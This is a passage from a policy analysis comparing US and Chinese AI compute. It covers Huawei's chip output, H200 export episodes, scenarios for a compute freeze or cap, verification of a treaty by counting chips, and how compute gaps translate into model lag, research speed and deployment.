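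Those percentages come from McGuire's generous case, in which Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In his central case, with half as many chips, Huawei's output is under 3% of Nvidia's and falls to 1% by 2027. The decline comes mostly from a widening gap in chip quality. McGuire found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and he expects them to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Under Huawei's own plans, its 2026 chips are rated for less processing power than its 2025 chip, and it won't have a chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027.

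The ratio of US to Chinese compute rises whenever the United States adds more than nine units for each unit China adds. If American buyers took three quarters of Nvidia's output and China relied on Huawei alone, then even in the generous case the United States would add about 19 units for each Chinese unit in 2026 and about 37 in 2027.

McGuire's method leaves out Huawei's Chinese rivals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, the research firm IDC counted 1.65 million AI chips from Chinese makers in 2025, about twice McGuire's generous figure for Huawei that year. Many of those chips were probably much weaker than Huawei's best. McGuire also leaves out the chips that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves, so his method undercounts US chips too.

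Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise 60%, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, 2026). But the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Revenue is a rough guide to computing power, and Huawei could be getting more performance for each dollar, but that performance would have to rise a great deal for Huawei to keep up.

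Bernstein, an investment research firm, is much more optimistic about China than McGuire, who expects China's shortage to get worse. According to Forkast, Bernstein projects that Chinese suppliers will hold 55% of their home market by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and that Chinese output will exceed demand by 2028. The two forecasts differ largely because Bernstein compares Chinese output with Chinese demand, which depends on what Chinese companies can afford, while McGuire compares it with Nvidia's production.

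Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts planned investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026 alone, and Alibaba's at $53 billion over three years. China could therefore become self-sufficient in AI chips and still fall further behind. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because they cannot get chips. If he is right, their demand would jump once supply improved, and Bernstein's surplus would disappear.

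### Memory, machines and electricity

Chinese chipmakers are shorter of high-bandwidth memory than of processors. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips, because it did not have enough memory. Each Huawei Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of this memory, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*.

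Futurum expects the shortage to ease. It reports that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, is shipping memory in 2026 equivalent to what South Korea's SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024, and plans the next generation for 2027. That would put China one product cycle behind. But the comparison covers only the type of memory, and a company can ship a new type for some time before it can make millions of stacks.

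The factories that make the processors have a harder problem. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that its foreign competitors use, and McGuire says it is stuck at a process Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. According to CSIS, SMIC reached that process in 2022 by exposing each pattern several times with older machines, which experts had not thought possible. In 2025 Huawei was reportedly testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine, with a target of volume production in 2027. If Huawei succeeds roughly on that schedule, forecasts based on SMIC's present limits will be too low from about 2028.

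China has an advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. Abundant power partly makes up for inefficient chips, because a data centre can run more of them. But it cannot make up for a shortage of chips, so for now it helps China less than abundant memory would.

Electricity could matter more by slowing the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile because constraints from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are tightening while China mobilises to close the gap. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more confident, and expects the United States to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028 (IANS 2026). If he is right and China keeps its present share of the rest, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, based on Epoch AI's count of chips by location, would rise from about 7 to 1 now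 to about 11 to 1.

### The H200 chips that Beijing discouraged

China could have increased its compute stock much faster by buying the chips Washington offered. The January 2026 rules allowed H200 sales with a 25% export tax. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so those orders came to about 1.25 units of compute, enough to more than double China's stock.

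Hardly any H200 chips reached China. In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no sales were final and that China's own policy was an obstacle, The Washington Times reports. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress on 14 July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

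The latest delivery figures are from August. By then, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and a few other companies might soon get similar shipments, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report. ByteDance's and Tencent's chips together make up 1% of the reported orders. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing was approving imports case by case, and that each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. Even if ByteDance and Tencent both received their full allowance, the chips would add only an eighth of a unit.

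McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a ploy to get permission for better chips. Washington then gave that permission, and Beijing still let in very few, which counts against his theory unless Beijing was holding out for even better chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted the outcome more accurately. It argued that China's drive to make its own chips long predates American controls, and that Beijing would keep customers on Huawei's products and use foreign chips to fill the gaps.

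The H200 episode also weakens the common assumption that China would import as many chips as Washington let it under a staged allowance. In 2026 China had something like an allowance and left most of it unused.

### Four paths to 2030

In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated how the ratio would change under two American policies. Under a transactional policy, Trump would let Chinese companies rent American compute through the big cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington would stop smuggling, restrict remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The paper considered each policy with both weak and strong growth in Chinese chipmaking. It compared compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, wherever it is.

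**Projected ratio of US to Chinese compute with no deal**

| American policy | Chinese chip production | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | weak | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Transactional | strong | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | weak | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | strong | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

This count includes the chips China rents, so the US lead starts at about 6 to 1. Freezing the ratio there would leave China with more compute relative to the US in 2027 than any of the four paths would. By 2030, the freeze would be better for China than just one of the four, the path with strict US enforcement and weak Chinese chip production. With strict enforcement and strong Chinese production, the ratio would fall back below 6 to 1 after about two and a half years if it declined steadily after 2027.

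From China's point of view, these estimates support a short freeze much better than a long one. If Chinese chip production is weak, American policy determines whether the estimated ratio ends at 5 to 1 or 17 to 1. The ratios under the transactional policy overstate China's position, however, because part of its compute would sit in American companies' data centres, where Washington could cut it off.

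Washington moved towards strict enforcement in November. A new Commerce Department rule stops Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres, requires licences for five countries through which chips had leaked, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres there with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

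Remote access made up more than a third of the compute that ChinaTalk credits to Chinese developers. If China lost all of it and Americans used those chips instead, ChinaTalk's ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from about 6 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Some access would probably survive, since Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

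Rhodium Group doubts that Washington will commit fully to either policy, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation. Its middle path would put the ratio between the two extremes. On this evidence, the American lead will probably grow until at least 2027. After that, the lead depends heavily on Chinese memory and lithography, and no forecast deserves much confidence.

### What Beijing appears to expect

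No public document gives the Chinese government's forecast of the ratio. The best evidence is its decisions on the H200, which suggest that it expects Chinese chipmakers to improve enough to justify some years of chip shortages. It would have had less reason to turn away a million good chips if it had expected to fall behind forever.

Chinese companies seem less patient. They placed the orders that Beijing then held up. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint.

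McGuire argued in a 2026 essay for CFR that Beijing sees its lag in AI, which he puts at eight months, as a gap it can overcome. At the only official talks on AI safety under President Biden, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. That fits a government that wants to catch up more than it wants limits, but it would also fit one that considered the controls unfair.

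The CSIS paper describes the strategy a Chinese planner might choose. Without needing parity, the planner pools enough chips for at least one Chinese laboratory to match the best American training runs, hides both weaknesses and strengths, and looks for chipmaking methods that avoid American restrictions. CSIS expects this strategy to fail in the long run if a frontier model requires millions of chips. A freeze would stop the largest American data centres from growing beyond what China could match, a benefit that Chinese critics of a slowdown rarely mention. But an American analyst invented this planner, and real Chinese officials may think differently.

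In Friedman's alternative reading, Chinese leaders fully understand the risks of AI and still prefer a weaker AI industry that nobody else controls. If so, their refusal of H200s is weak evidence of how fast they expect to catch up. They would care about the share of its chips that China makes as well as the total number. A freeze that let Chinese factories replace imported chips might then be easier for them to accept than one would expect from the ratio.

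### Threatening to throttle trade

Salib and Goldstein expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they recommend that Washington prepare to threaten severe trade restrictions to win a mutual deal.

Such a threat would work by making refusal worse for China. Washington could most obviously restrict chip exports and rented compute. If Chinese chip production is weak, Rhodium Group's figures put the 2030 ratio at 5 to 1 under transactional policy and 17 to 1 under strict enforcement. A freeze at 6 to 1 would then be better for China than strict enforcement, though worse than transactional policy. If production is strong, the ratio is 3 to 1 under transactional policy and 5 to 1 under strict enforcement, so China would do better by refusing the freeze in either case. A threat to chip supplies would therefore persuade Beijing only if it doubted its own chipmakers, or if Washington also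 offered better terms than a freeze.

US restrictions on ordinary trade would hurt China however well its chip factories did, because its exporters would lose American customers. The restrictions would also raise prices for American buyers, so a Chinese negotiator might doubt that Washington would keep them in place for long.

For the threat to work, Beijing also has to believe that Washington would hold back if China signed. If it expects the restrictions to come anyway, it has no reason to accept a cap to avoid them. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls whether or not China cooperates, and the November rule tightened them without asking China for any limit on AI. To make its promise believable, Washington would have to offer to suspend particular measures on a known schedule, which many supporters of the controls would oppose.

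McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks. He proposes a "maximum pressure" campaign to close the remaining loopholes and extend the American lead in AI from eight months to between 18 and 24 months. Once the Chinese government saw a wide and growing gap, he argues, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI. If the United States is growing faster, China has reason to want a freeze, which would keep the gap from widening. But as the American position gets stronger, it will be harder to persuade Americans to accept limits.

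China can retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes China as a more confident negotiator than when it signed a trade deal in Trump's first term, less dependent on American customers and willing to withhold critical minerals and magnets, as it did with rare earths in 2025. The last exchange of threats ended that October, when Trump and Xi met in South Korea. China paused its broadest mineral controls, and the United States withdrew a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of companies already restricted.

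Timing also favours China at first. A factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks, while a country denied new chips can keep using its old ones for years. China's advantage could shrink as other countries open mines and refineries, but Chinese chipmakers would be improving over the same period. A threat to restrict trade might still work if the United States first built up stocks of magnets and minerals. Without those stocks, the United States could start a trade war that both governments find too expensive to continue, and they would still have no AI agreement.

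### Terms that both governments could accept

Friedman doubts that the US and China can reach a deal, with or without threats. He says Plan A's offers to China, such as published methods and time to catch up, are the concessions most likely to make the agreement unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". He thinks better inspections cannot help if one government dislikes the division of benefits they protect.

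To examine his argument with numbers, suppose each government would accept a ratio of US to Chinese compute up to a third worse for itself than the one it expects with no deal, because a deal also makes AI safer. If both expect 9 to 1, China would accept up to 12 to 1 and the United States would accept as low as 6 to 1, so any ratio in that range would suit both. If the United States instead expects 17 to 1 and China expects 5 to 1, the United States would insist on at least 11 to 1 and China on no more than about 7 to 1, so no ratio would suit both.

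In this example, the two governments fail to agree because each is optimistic. Friedman is right that both could fear uncontrolled AI and still not find terms, but inspections could help more than he allows. If inspectors counted each country's chips and factory output, the governments' forecasts might move closer together, and there could then be a range of ratios both would accept. More fear would have the same effect, because each government would be willing to give up more. McGuire observes that the United States and the Soviet Union reached no real agreement on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both.

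A deal can also cover more than a single ratio. The naval powers of 1922 traded battleships against island bases, and negotiators today could trade chips against the length of the agreement, access to equipment or inspection rights. A short freeze might suit both governments if China's expects to be strong by 2030 and America's expects to be strong until then.

Friedman would start with smaller steps. He suggests that the two countries notify each other of certain activities, let outsiders into declared civilian data centres, agree on tests for particular catastrophic abilities and tie some relief from export controls to good conduct. None of these steps sets a ratio between the two countries' compute, so neither government has to accept second place. The steps would slow AI very little by themselves, but they would give both governments practice with inspections before they had to rely on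 them.

### American opponents of any cap

Some Americans object to a cap because they think it would help China. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research group sceptical of arms control, published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). Dodge and Hochberg believe Beijing wants such limits because it is behind in models and hardware, so slowing everyone else while it speeds up is its "net advantage". They think it also intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey.

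Their alternative is to deny China chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud access and expertise while the United States develops AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold over these supplies will have a half-life of five to ten years, and think good enforcement could extend it to ten. That is long compared with forecasts of when AI might become very powerful. The estimates also imply that American leverage will shrink, which could be an argument for negotiating while it is strong.

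R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis hotlines but warns Washington not to sign any limits. It cites Japan, which left the naval treaties in 1934 and built the ships it wanted, after other navies had spent years designing theirs to fit the rules. It also cites the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

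The naval example only weakly supports R Street's argument, because Japan lost the most when the limits ended. China might also lose the most if it left a compute treaty. The biological weapons example is more worrying, because the other members did not expect the violation.

AI chips are harder to hide than germs. Under a freeze at 9 units to 1, China would have to add 8 units in secret, nearly 13 million H100-equivalents, to reach parity. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, those chips would need about 18 gigawatts, the output of some 18 large nuclear reactors. R Street says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage because nobody can judge a model's ability by counting its parameters, the numbers inside it. That is a fair objection to a limit on models, but compliance with a compute cap would be measured by counting chips.

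Cheating on a smaller scale is a real danger. Nanos and colleagues report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China despite American controls. At the same power per chip, that is about 1.1 million H100s. If China secretly added that many, a 9 to 1 ratio would fall to between 5 and 6 to 1, still well short of parity. Most of those chips were smuggled or diverted through commercial channels, which a treaty could open to inspectors on both sides. But Dodge and Hochberg would not expect China to allow the inspections.

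Their account of Beijing's motives is less convincing. Chinese officials and state media responded with suspicion to the American calls for a slowdown in September, which they would presumably have welcomed if a cap were so good for China. China does promote international AI institutions, including a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, but these would share technology and write rules, and China could join them without having to stop building.

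Dodge and Hochberg fear that a cap would help China catch up, while Beijing fears that a cap would stop it from catching up. Both could be right about different caps. An equal national cap would halt the United States while China grew, as the American opponents say. A freeze that both countries obeyed would improve China's relative position only if the American lead was about to widen. So even if neither country cheated, an American who expects export controls to keep widening the lead has a reason to oppose a freeze, while one who expects China to catch up soon should find a freeze attractive.

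### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Whether China would do better with a cap depends mostly on how fast the two countries' compute stocks grow, which is hard to measure because analysts don't count chips the same way each year. If American compute doubled, China would have to add one unit, about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, to hold the ratio at 9 to 1. If American compute tripled, China would have to add two. McGuire's forecasts for Huawei in 2026 range from 1 to 2 million chips. If each chip performed at 60% of an H100, which is DeepSeek's estimate for the Ascend 910C, they would supply 0.4 to 0.75 of a unit.

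Other signs would show whether that is about to change:

- Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960, its first chip better than an H200, at the end of 2027. Production in the millions would mean that both the memory shortage and SMIC's limits were easing.
- American companies may fail to get power for data centres they have already paid for. Idle chips would slow American growth even if Nvidia kept selling.
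- A year of trade records from Malaysia and its neighbours would show how much the November rule had reduced smuggling.
- If Beijing began to approve H200 imports by the hundred thousand, it would probably have lost some confidence in its own chipmakers.

These would test the forecasts but not Friedman's claim about terms. Testing that would require one government to propose a ratio, a duration or a price in private talks and hear the other's answer. The two countries could also test the opponents' prediction of cheating on a small scale by declaring a few data centres each, admitting inspectors and seeing whether the counts matched power use and sales records. Success would show that inspectors can check declared sites, though finding undeclared ones is harder.

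CSIS expects China to conceal its most important advances, so Americans may learn of them only a year or two later. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict enforcement and strong Chinese production, the ratio starts to move in China's favor after 2027. With a delay that long, Washington might still believe in 2029 that its lead was growing.

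## Whether fewer chips would mean weaker AI under a cap

A freeze would hold China to a ninth of American compute, but that would not make Chinese AI nine times weaker. Chips affect how good a model a country can train, how fast its researchers find better methods, and how much AI it can run. Chinese models trail American ones by only months despite the compute gap, and having fewer chips probably slows research by much less than a factor of nine. The gap in how much AI each country can run is harder to close, because a method that gets more work out of each Chinese chip will soon do the same for American chips.

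### How far Chinese models trail in late 2026

Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones range from under two months to eight, mostly because evaluators use different tests. In April CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of about two months. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 came within 3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, for which no developer could have prepared, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that favoured American models.

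The Chinese company Moonshot announced a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), found it only about a month and a half behind on an index that favours everyday coding and office tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on an Epoch AI index that allows for the difficulty of each test. Both lags are the time since an American model reached Kimi K3's level. On the analyst's central projections, Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, between December 2026 and March 2027, a lag of 8.6 to 11 months.

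Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, such as the 2.7% in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) or the 3% in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such figures are a poor measure of power, because two models can both score above 95% on an easy test and differ greatly on a hard one. In a British and American government test of cyberattack ability, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A defence ministry would care more about that gap than about the average gap.

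Rankings can also mislead, because a model can rank high and still score well below the leaders. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi has at times ranked fourth in the world, but its score of 46 or 47 is still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, which remains a reasonable middle figure.

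### Why the models are so close

Part of the explanation is that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, by Parrack's estimate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year. The largest company-owned AI systems have been growing 2.7-fold a year. If training runs grow at the same pace, the two trends multiply a developer's effective training compute by about eight each year. By this rough calculation, a developer with 3.5 times less compute is ln 3.5 / ln 8.1 = 0.6 years behind, or about seven months.

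That matches the observed average, though partly by luck, since the calculation assumes that both countries get new methods at the same time. Under a freeze on compute, models would improve only through better methods, and the lag would become ln 3.5 / ln 3 = 1.14 years, or nearly 14 months. Chinese models would be no further behind in ability, but they would take twice as long to match a given US model. Beijing could easily read the longer delay as proof that the agreement was hurting China.

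Chinese labs' efficiency explains less of how close their models are to American ones than people often assume. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with perhaps a tenth of the computation used for OpenAI's o1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), though the figure for o1 is speculative. A shortage of chips pushes developers to try risky ideas that save computation. But American labs can adopt those ideas too, and Google and OpenAI, which have far more compute, produced many of the biggest advances.

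Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps the follower much more than the leader, so Chinese developers gain more from it. Epoch AI's essay gives a rough guess that it can cut the computation needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It also takes little data. Developers have used about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) to distill R1 into smaller models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The method works less well as the copy gets smaller. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters (internal numbers) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

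Distillation also can't take China past the United States, and American companies can stop it by keeping their best models to themselves. A cap might give them more reason to do so, since they could no longer stay ahead by building larger data centres.

Published research spreads more evenly. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. The United States learns from China in the same way, especially because Chinese developers publish so much.

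China could also put more of its chips into one project. The AI Futures Project estimated that China had 15% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, about as many as Google alone. In its scenario, China starts pooling chips in 2026 until one national project has 10% of the world total, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. The gap between the leading projects would then be 2 to 1 or less, compared with 5 to 1 between the countries.

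At today's ratio of nine to one, pooling would help less. If China put two thirds of its compute into a single project and the leading American company had a fifth of the American total, the gap would be 2.7 to 1. Under a freeze, pooling would reduce the lag from 14 months to 11, and every other Chinese developer would have to share the remaining third. China has not pooled its compute this way so far. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier developers in the US and a changing group of dozens in China.

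Some of China's success came from chips outside the country, which a count by location leaves out. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that China can match American models with a ninth of the chips.

### How compute converts into research speed

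Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast, if their AI is equally capable. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power *k*, then *k* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51. A lab would then need about four times the compute to double its speed.

The estimate assumes that research "parallelizes imperfectly". A lab with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments at once, but some will duplicate each other, and researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment. If they could divide the work perfectly, the exponent would be 1. An exponent of one half is plausible, but other values would change the result a good deal.

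**How much faster American research would be**

| Exponent | Leading labs, 3.5 to 1 | Whole countries, 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.7 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 9 times |

The last column applies only if the labs in each country share their results, which American companies mostly do not.

With a 1.9-fold research edge, the American lab would make as much progress in one year as the Chinese lab would in almost 23 months, so its lead should grow by nearly 11 months a year if nothing leaked. In July 2025 CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise expected the gap in AI capability to widen if technical trends continued and chip controls increasingly held China back. But the gap has not widened steadily since 2023, so either the research edge is smaller than Parrack thinks or Chinese labs make up most of the difference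 by copying. A freeze would therefore leave China's research much further behind if American labs also became good at keeping secrets.

More researchers could partly make up for fewer chips, but the AI Futures Project concludes that even a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make little difference. It models a case in which AI multiplies the pool of top research talent by 1,000 while compute stays the same. Progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

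That conclusion seems too strong. A 25-fold gain from 1,000 times the talent implies an exponent of 0.47. At that rate, four times as many researchers would work 1.9 times as fast, which would cancel Parrack's American edge. But China probably does not have such an advantage. The AI Futures Project is itself unsure, and according to Epoch AI's essay, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences.

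The number of human researchers will also matter less as AI systems do more of the research, because those systems need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. According to Epoch AI's essay, this will probably become important within a few years and could widen the gap in ability even if the compute ratio never changed. A freeze signed in 2026 might therefore be worse for Chinese research in 2030 than it looked when it was signed.

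### How much compute past advances needed

In a July 2025 study, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, directly measured how much computation past advances took. He looked at 36 improvements to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, that were used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he found the original research paper, added up the computation in its experiments where the paper gave enough detail, and noted how powerful the hardware was. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

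Barnett then asked which of these advances researchers could still have made if they were limited to eight H100s, or to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Either limit would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such advances dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow them in rival countries.

However, the computation behind a typical advance grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median advance in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP on about 1,000 H100s. China's one unit of compute is 1,600 times that many chips, so it could still run a great many experiments under a freeze. A strict limit on each developer could constrain experiments in both countries.

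The study probably understates how much compute research takes. Barnett counts only experiments that appeared in published papers, so he misses failed attempts and much of the later testing of whether ideas hold up in large models. He also leaves out the closed American labs and all training after the first stage. But researchers with fewer chips would presumably waste less compute.

Epoch AI's essay, published nine months later, gives some evidence that good ideas take more compute to find than Barnett's totals suggest. AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, and even MiniMax and Zhipu, which have little compute, use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. They would be unlikely to do this if good ideas took so little compute to find. A proper test would need the labs' internal records, including records of their failures.

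Barnett's result is compatible with Parrack's. A Chinese lab could have made most of these discoveries with the chips it has, but an American lab with more chips could have tried more ideas at once and probably found the good ones sooner. Under a freeze, China could still do research, but it would take somewhat longer.

### The number of copies each country can run

Even if China matched American models, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. Chinese developers are good at making models cheap to run, which narrows that gap a little. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with the American model closest to it in ability and price, and found that DeepSeek's cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more, and was lower on five of seven tests. Price is only a rough guide to computation. But even if Chinese models needed half as much computation for each task, the American advantage would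 still be 4.5 to 1, and American companies could study DeepSeek's methods to regain the rest of their advantage. Other Chinese models are less efficient. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that model produced 150 million tokens to complete the index's tests, while the median comparable model needed 87 million.

The number of AI copies a country runs matters little while people do nearly all the work. Suppose China has four human workers for every American one, the United States has nine times as many AI workers as China, and each AI worker does as much as one person. If China has about one AI worker for every ten human workers, the two countries' total workforces are about equal. If China has one for every human worker, the United States has 37 workers for every 8 in China. As AI does more of the work, the ratio of total workers approaches 9 to 1 in favor of the United States.

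ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* predicts that the American advantage will compound because AI workers make the economy grow, and gives drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research as examples. A freeze would interrupt part of that process because American companies could no longer spend their extra profits on more chips, though they could still spend them on laboratories, factories and weapons.

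Nine times as many AI workers would produce less than nine times as much, because the ninth analyst on a problem usually adds less than the first, and AI workers that design drones or drugs also need factories and test sites. China has a lot of industry and is ahead in robots, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index. The nine-to-one ratio matters most in work done entirely on computers, such as finding software flaws, analysing intelligence or writing code.

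China's use of AI could also keep growing under a freeze. If better methods cut the computation needed for each task by two-thirds each year, China's one unit would do nine times as much work after two years, as much as the whole American stock does today. The American stock would by then do 81 units' worth. Chinese hospitals would benefit from this growth, but it wouldn't reassure the Chinese military, because the US could still do nine times as much work.

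Compute also affects influence abroad. RAND points out that China's compute shortage limits the AI services and chips it can offer other countries, even though Beijing has promised to help them. Chinese developers have partly reduced this limitation by releasing model weights, which let a company in Brazil or Indonesia run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own hardware. A freeze on Chinese chips would not stop that unless it also covered the users' countries.

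### Wide use as China's main aim

Many analysts think Chinese policy prioritizes wide use of AI over building the most capable model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other areas of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's policy focus. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan seems to focus mostly on factories, schools, hospitals and public services.

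The companies' behaviour partly fits this view. Bloomberg Intelligence says American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese firms take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). But a company short of chips would have to work that way whatever its goals. Moonshot has trained one of the largest open models in the world, and according to Epoch AI's essay, China's latest Five-Year Plan shows signs of a stronger push for artificial general intelligence.

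If Beijing does care most about wide use, a per-run cap would do little harm to China's plan, because factories and clinics can do a great deal with models below the frontier, and Chinese companies could keep adding chips to run them. A freeze would limit those chips, which the plan needs most. Chinese negotiators might then accept a strict limit on training that American companies would hate, but refuse a freeze that left both countries free to train whatever they could.

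### Caps that would leave a lasting disadvantage

The effects on models, research and deployment can be compared for each kind of cap. The research figures assume an exponent of one half and no copying.

**American advantage under each cap, starting from 9 to 1 in compute**

| Cap | Best new model | Research speed | AI in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | months ahead | 1.9 to 3 times | 9 to 1 |
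| Growth limit | months ahead | 1.9 to 3 times | 9 to 1 |
| Low per-run cap | small | 1.9 to 3 times at first | 9 to 1 at first |
| Equal cap on research compute | small | small | above 9 to 1 at first |
| Equal national cap, once China reaches it | small | small | small |

A freeze or a growth limit would make China's disadvantage in AI use last as long as the agreement. Under a per-run cap or a limit on research compute, China would start with the same disadvantage but could close the gap by building more computing capacity, if it can get the chips. China's disadvantage in models is the least durable, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones for years. It could still become serious if American companies stopped publishing, blocked distillation and kept their best systems for their own use.

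The American rule of November 2026 is about to test how much chips matter for models. Under the rule, data centres outside the United States need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to KIberblick. That is enough for many experiments but far too little to serve millions of users. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its foreign compute.

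According to ChinaTalk, remote access supplied about 36% of the compute that Chinese developers use. If a leading Chinese lab lost that share, the American compute advantage would rise from 3.5 times to about 5.5 times, and the formula that gives a seven-month lag today would give a lag of nearly ten months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, likewise reports that the lag could reach nine months. If CAISI repeated its tests in late 2027 and still found a lag of seven or eight months, compute would matter less for models than the formula implies. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because American companies are also cracking down on distillation.

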